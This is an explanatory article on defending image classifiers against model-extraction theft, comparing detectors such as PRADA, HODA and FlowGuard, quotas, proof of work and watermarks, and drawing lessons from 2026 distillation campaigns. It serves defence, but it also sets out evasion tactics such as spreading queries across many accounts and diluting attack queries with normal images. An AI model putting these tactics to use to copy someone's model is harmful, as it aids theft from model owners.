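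Most real CIFAR-10 images are easy for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but few images from other collections are. HODA counts how many of a client's queries have each difficulty and compares this profile *H*<sub>u</sub> with the normal profile *H*<sub>n</sub>:

$$\text{distance}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(H_u,H_n)}{\sigma_u\,\sigma_n}$$

The distance ranges from 0, when the two profiles have the same shape, to 2. In an invented example, normal inputs have difficulties 0 to 4 in proportions of 70%, 12%, 8%, 6% and 4%. A client with 66%, 14%, 9%, 6% and 5% has a distance of 0.0006, while one with 20%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 20% has a distance of 1.08. With five snapshots and 100 queries, the alarm threshold for CIFAR-10 was 0.044.

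The researchers simulated 10,000 honest users and 10,000 attackers for each type of attack. The table gives their results for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Detector | Queries per client | Caught, altered images | Caught, Knockoff Nets | Honest users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PRADA** | 500 | 94% to 97% | 2% to 4% | 0.05% |
| **HODA, 5 snapshots** | 100 | 100% | 94% | 0.01% |
| **HODA, 11 snapshots** | 100 | 100% | 100% | 0.02% |

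The honest users in this test sent random images from the CIFAR-10 test set, so their queries were about as typical as possible. Real customers send blurred photographs and pictures of objects the developers never thought of, and would probably trigger more false alarms. HODA also can't be expected to catch an attacker who has in-distribution data, since such an attacker's profile looks normal. When 90% of an attacker's queries were normal images, HODA did not reliably catch Knockoff Nets against the CIFAR-10 classifier even after 4,000 queries, although the normal images made the attack ten times as long.

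Evading PRADA takes about as much extra effort. Juuti and colleagues estimate that an attacker who knew the detection threshold would need at least 4 to 11 times as many queries. In their most expensive case, 10,000 queries become about 110,000, which would cost $165 at the cloud price used earlier. That price would hardly deter a competitor, but the extra queries also take time and use up quotas.

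### Drift from one query to the next

Queries made by a pre-trained image generator are harder to recognise because they resemble real photographs. Thesia and Suthar published a detector for them together with their DiMEx attack. It makes two checks. First, several small models, each trained on part of the owner's data, classify the query, and the detector flags it if too few agree with the main classifier. Second, the detector looks for steady movement in one direction. If *h*<sub>*j*</sub> is the classifier's internal description of query *j*, and *v*<sub>*j*</sub> = *h*<sub>*j*</sub> − *h*<sub>*j*−1</sub> is the step from the query before it, the drift over a window of *k* queries is the average cosine similarity of successive steps:

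$$S=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j}\frac{v_j\cdot v_{j+1}}{\lVert v_j\rVert\,\lVert v_{j+1}\rVert}$$

*S* is 1 if every step goes in the same direction. On CIFAR-10, DiMEx's success rate fell from 84.9% to 55.4% with only the first check, to 41.2% with only the second, and to 21.6% with both. PRADA lowered it only to 61.2%. The two checks added 1.8 milliseconds per query and reduced accuracy for honest users by 1.4%.

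It is unclear why the second check works. Thesia and Suthar expect honest traffic to score about 0, but independent queries should score about −0.5, because when one query happens to lie far to one side, the step towards it and the step away from it point in roughly opposite directions. DiMEx sends sets of random variants around a chosen point, so the steps within each set should also score about −0.5.

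The paper gives no false-alarm rate, and queries from a customer who submits successive frames of a video would also drift steadily. An owner should measure the score on real traffic before relying on it.

### Queries spread over many accounts

All three detectors need a history of each client's queries, and an attacker with many accounts can keep each history short. If a detector needs 100 queries before it can judge a client, an attacker can escape it by splitting 50,000 queries across 500 accounts. The earlier attack that copied a CIFAR-10 classifier with 5,000 hard labels would need only 50 accounts. Data-free attacks are harder to hide this way because they use more queries. DisGUIDE's 3.13 million queries would require about 31,000 accounts, and DFME's 20 million would require 200,000. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues assume that each account belongs to a separate user with an email address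 or phone number, but this requirement does not prevent one person from holding several accounts.

*FlowGuard* (June 2026) avoids the problem by judging each query on its own. It is meant for the energy-system intrusion detectors mentioned earlier, which classify network traffic as normal or hostile.

The owner trains a second network on legitimate inputs. This network moves an input *x* through a series of small steps to a point *z*<sub>0</sub> in a simple bell-shaped distribution *p*<sub>0</sub>. The input's log-likelihood is then

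$$\log p(x)=\log p_0(z_0)-\int_0^1 \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial z}\right)dt$$

where *v* is the velocity at which the network moves points, and the integral corrects for the stretching and squeezing of space along the way. Synthetic queries tend to be unlikely under a model of real data, so FlowGuard blocks any query whose score is below a threshold. In a small demonstration with a threshold of 5,000, five real images scored between 8,479 and 16,886, and five queries from the MAZE attack scored between −1,504 and −1,349.

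The main test used 200 attack queries and 200 real images. The attack queries came from either a single client or 100 clients. FDINet, the third detector in the table, checks for distortions in the classifier's internal features.

| Detector | Attack queries caught, one client | Attack queries caught, 100 clients | Real images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PRADA** | 83% to 84% | 0% | 0% |
| **FDINet** | 55% to 100% | 50% to 100% | 53% |
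| **FlowGuard** | 97% to 100% | 97% to 100% | 17% |

The first row and *D-ADD* appear to conflict because the two papers tested PRADA against different data-free attacks. The drop to 0% was inevitable because 200 queries divided among 100 clients leaves two each, and two distances are too few to test for a bell curve. A complete MAZE attack of 30 million queries would still leave 300,000 per client. The experiment shows that FlowGuard doesn't need a query history, but not that 100 accounts would hide a real data-free attack from PRADA.

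FlowGuard's false alarms are a more serious problem, since a customer who sends 100 ordinary images would have about 17 of them blocked. The scores separated DisGUIDE's queries almost perfectly from real images, so a lower threshold would help against that attack, but it would probably let more MAZE queries through. The test used one victim model, single runs and only CIFAR-10 images, so there is no result yet for energy-system traffic. A filter that blocks unusual inputs could hide new kinds of intrusion from an intrusion detector, because they may look unlike anything in the training data. FlowGuard also offers no protection against a thief who sends real data.

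### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when attackers are rare. Suppose 10 of a service's 100,000 clients are attackers, and the detector catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of honest clients. It would flag 9 attackers and about 1,000 honest clients.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attackers** | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| **Honest clients** | about 1,000 | about 98,990 | 99,990 |

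If *π* is the share of clients who are attackers, *r* the detection rate and *a* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are correct is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+a(1-\pi)}=\frac{9}{9+999.9}\approx 0.9\%$$

An owner who banned every flagged client would lose about 111 honest customers for each thief banned. Checking every alert by hand would take 84 hours, at five minutes per alert.

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last attacker. With HODA's laboratory false-alarm rate of 0.02%, the same service would get about 20 false alerts and up to 10 true ones, which one person could review in an afternoon. A second test can also help. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, both tests would flag about 8 attackers and 10 honest clients. PRADA and HODA both examine the inputs, so the same unusual customers may fail both. Payment records are a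 better second test because they have little to do with what the pictures look like.

Some published false-alarm rates are measured per block of queries rather than per client. Juuti and colleagues divided each simulated client's 6,000 queries into 120 blocks of 50 and counted the share of blocks with an alarm. At a rate of 0.1% per block, a client would average 0.12 flagged blocks, so up to 12% of such clients could receive a false alarm. An owner should ask how many alerts to expect from a year of normal use.

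Because most alerts are false, the first response should be tolerable to an honest customer. The owner can slow the account down, ask who is behind it, or withhold probabilities while someone investigates. Altering outputs is riskier, because an honest customer wouldn't know the answers were wrong.

### Quotas, prices and proof of work

Limiting every client doesn't require an accurate detector, but it burdens honest clients too. A quota works best when honest use is low and predictable. If 99% of customers send fewer than 300 queries a month, a default monthly limit of 500 inconveniences few customers and makes a 50,000-query attack from one account take more than eight years. The remaining 1% may include the largest customers, who need a way to request a higher limit. A thief can also request a higher limit or open more accounts, so the quota should apply to each verified organisation or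 payment method rather than each login.

Prices would have to rise sharply to deter theft. At the cloud price used earlier, 50,000 queries cost $75. To raise that to $10,000, the owner would have to charge 20 cents per query, and a hospital that submits 1,000 scans a day would then pay $73,000 a year. Charging more only above a certain volume would protect small customers, but large ones would still pay more, and a thief with many accounts could keep each one below that volume.

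Proof of work requires the client's computer to solve a puzzle before it receives an answer. The owner can check the solution almost instantly, but finding it takes many attempts. The total computation depends on the number of queries, so an attacker can't reduce it by spreading them across accounts.

Computing is cheap, so short puzzles add little to the thief's bill. If a processor core costs 5 cents an hour, a one-second puzzle for each of 50,000 queries adds about 70 cents to the $75 bill. Doubling the bill would take puzzles of nearly two minutes each. An honest customer on a phone would wait even longer and drain the battery, while the thief could rent faster machines.

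If the owner set harder puzzles only for suspicious queries, most honest customers would avoid the extra delay. A customer flagged by mistake would have to wait but would not lose the account. The owner would still need a detector to decide which queries are suspicious, and customers with unusual inputs would wait most often.

### Lessons from the 2026 campaigns

Extraction campaigns against language models can be large and spread across many accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February averaged about 670 per account. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, or word fragments, since late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, also from September,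 dates the first activity the company observed to early July. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, or fewer than four per user, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. The company linked related activity to over 15,000 users and stopped it by 28 July.

These reports come from the companies that were targeted and from their government. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI gave no hard evidence that people at the Chinese company Moonshot AI were behind part of the activity. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, Moonshot had denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, and OpenAI did not say how many requests succeeded.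 The number of user accounts involved is less open to dispute than who controlled them, because a provider can count accounts in its own logs.

The main lesson for a classifier's owner is to look for connections between accounts, such as the identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing that Anthropic found. The owner can then combine the linked accounts' histories and run PRADA or HODA on them as if they came from one client. Neither test can detect anything from one user's four queries, but 16,000 from a linked group are more than enough. The owner needs to check the links first, because employees of one honest company may also share a payment card and working hours.

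The three agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and comparing activity across providers. A classifier's owner can do both, and comparing activity matters most if several cloud platforms or resellers offer the same model. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes combining automated classifiers with investigations of coordinated activity. Because many alerts are false, a smaller service needs the investigations as much as the automated detection.

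Query volume is a less useful sign of theft for classifiers than for language models. A thief may need only 5,000 queries to copy an image classifier, about 0.03% of the exchanges Anthropic counted, and a normal customer might send that many in a week. The content of queries also reveals less. A language model's provider can notice thousands of variations on one instruction, all aimed at the same skill, but a photograph sent to an image classifier gives no hint of what the sender will do with the answer.

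### Watermarks and fingerprints

An owner who missed the theft may still be able to show that a rival's classifier is a copy. One way is a watermark, a secret behaviour that the owner builds into the classifier, usually a chosen wrong label for certain key images. A suspect model that gives the same wrong labels probably learned them from the owner's classifier. Another way is a fingerprint, which uses behaviour the classifier already has, such as its particular mistakes. A fingerprint requires no change to the classifier, but copies often reproduce only some of its mistakes, and independently trained models share some of them too.

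Older watermarks survive in an exact copy of the model but often disappear when a thief trains a substitute. If the key images are abstract paintings, for example, a thief who sends photographs of animals and vehicles never sees the secret labels, so the substitute doesn't learn them.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTracer*, tie the watermark more closely to the classifier's main task. The owner picks four classes that differ widely from one another, shrinks an image from each to a quarter of its size and joins them into a collage. The secret label for these collages is the class that an ordinary model would be least likely to choose. During training, an extra term pulls each input's features towards the centre of its labelled class and pushes them away from the others:

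$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{watermark}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{coupling}}$$

The weights *λ* set how much each part counts. The classifier then uses the same features to recognise cats and lorries as it does to produce the secret label, so a thief who copies its ordinary behaviour tends to copy the watermark too. Finally, the owner simulates a theft and keeps 2,000 collages that trigger the watermark in both the original and the stolen copy, but not in a model trained without the watermark.

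Yang and colleagues treat a model as stolen if it assigns the secret label to more than 20% of the key images. The table shows their results for thieves who received only hard labels. The victim models were 85.59% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 50.72% on CIFAR-100.

| Victim's task | Attack | Copy's accuracy | Key images given the secret label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | Altered seed images | 57.98% | 77.10% |
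| | Knockoff Nets | 67.01% | 74.70% |
| | DFME | 16.69% | 97.15% |
| **CIFAR-100** | Altered seed images | 14.07% | 31.50% |
| | Knockoff Nets | 34.18% | 100% |
| | DFME | 5.18% | 75.60% |

Every copy passed the 20% threshold. With the abstract-painting watermark, the Knockoff Nets copies scored 25.18% on CIFAR-10 and 1.08% on CIFAR-100. The Knockoff Nets rows are the most relevant, because few thieves would want the other copies. The DFME copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier is barely better than guessing, and a bad copy can score highly by giving the secret label to almost everything.

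Clean models gave none of the key images the secret label. This is partly because the owner discards collages that fool a clean model, but the rate was only 0.07% before that step. A competitor's honestly trained model may behave differently, so the owner should test the key images on many independent models, including some that started from the same public network.

The watermark also survived some attempts to remove it. A CIFAR-10 copy with its weights rounded to 4 bits was still 70.35% accurate and gave the secret label to 99.40% of the key images. Rounding to 3 bits weakened the watermark but also reduced accuracy to 11.99%, too low for the copy to be useful to a thief.

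An owner can add Neural Honeytrace, another design, to a deployed classifier without retraining it. The owner compares each query with a hidden trigger pattern and shifts the output towards a chosen class when the two are similar. A substitute trained on these outputs learns to associate the trigger with that class. However, the method changes the answers that customers receive.

A watermark can provide evidence that one model learned from another, but the owner needs account records to show who sent the queries, whether they broke a contract and whether the current seller knew where the model came from. The owner should also deposit a dated digital fingerprint of the key images with a third party before releasing the classifier. Otherwise, a thief could claim that the owner searched for suitable images afterwards.

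The owner must also be able to query the suspect model. A thief who sells access to the copy can refuse inputs that look like collages. A thief who keeps the copy private, for example to prepare adversarial examples, may never expose it to a test. Even a successful test comes after the theft, and the thief may already have sold the copy. Watermarks can support a legal claim and may deter a company with a reputation to lose, but they don't keep the classifier secret.

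### Offline devices

Detection is hardest when the model runs on an offline device, because the queries never reach the model's owner. The detector would have to run on the device and keep its records where the user can't erase them.

The published detectors are also hard to run on small hardware. In tests by Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, PRADA averaged 0.47 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor when monitoring clients with 500 queries each. It also has to store most of a client's earlier inputs, which took between 1 and 30 megabytes in the original experiments. HODA took only a millisecond and stored a few numbers per client, but it needs five or eleven predictions for every query. A phone could run that many predictions for a small classifier, but a battery-powered sensor probably couldn't.

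Juuti and colleagues point out that blocking works well when a single client uses a model isolated in protected hardware, because the attacker can't switch to another account. The attacker could still buy more devices and get 5,000 answers by sending 100 queries to each of 50 devices. This would be expensive if the devices were industrial machines, but cheap if the model came with a free app.

Watermarks don't depend on a connection, but app developers often ship models in a format that can't be retrained. *THEMIS*, by Huang and colleagues, includes a tool that reconstructs an editable version of such a model and calculates the watermark's parameters without training. An app store could use it to mark models whose developers lack the expertise. But a thief could use the same kind of editing to remove a watermark, so the owner should test whether the mark survives it.
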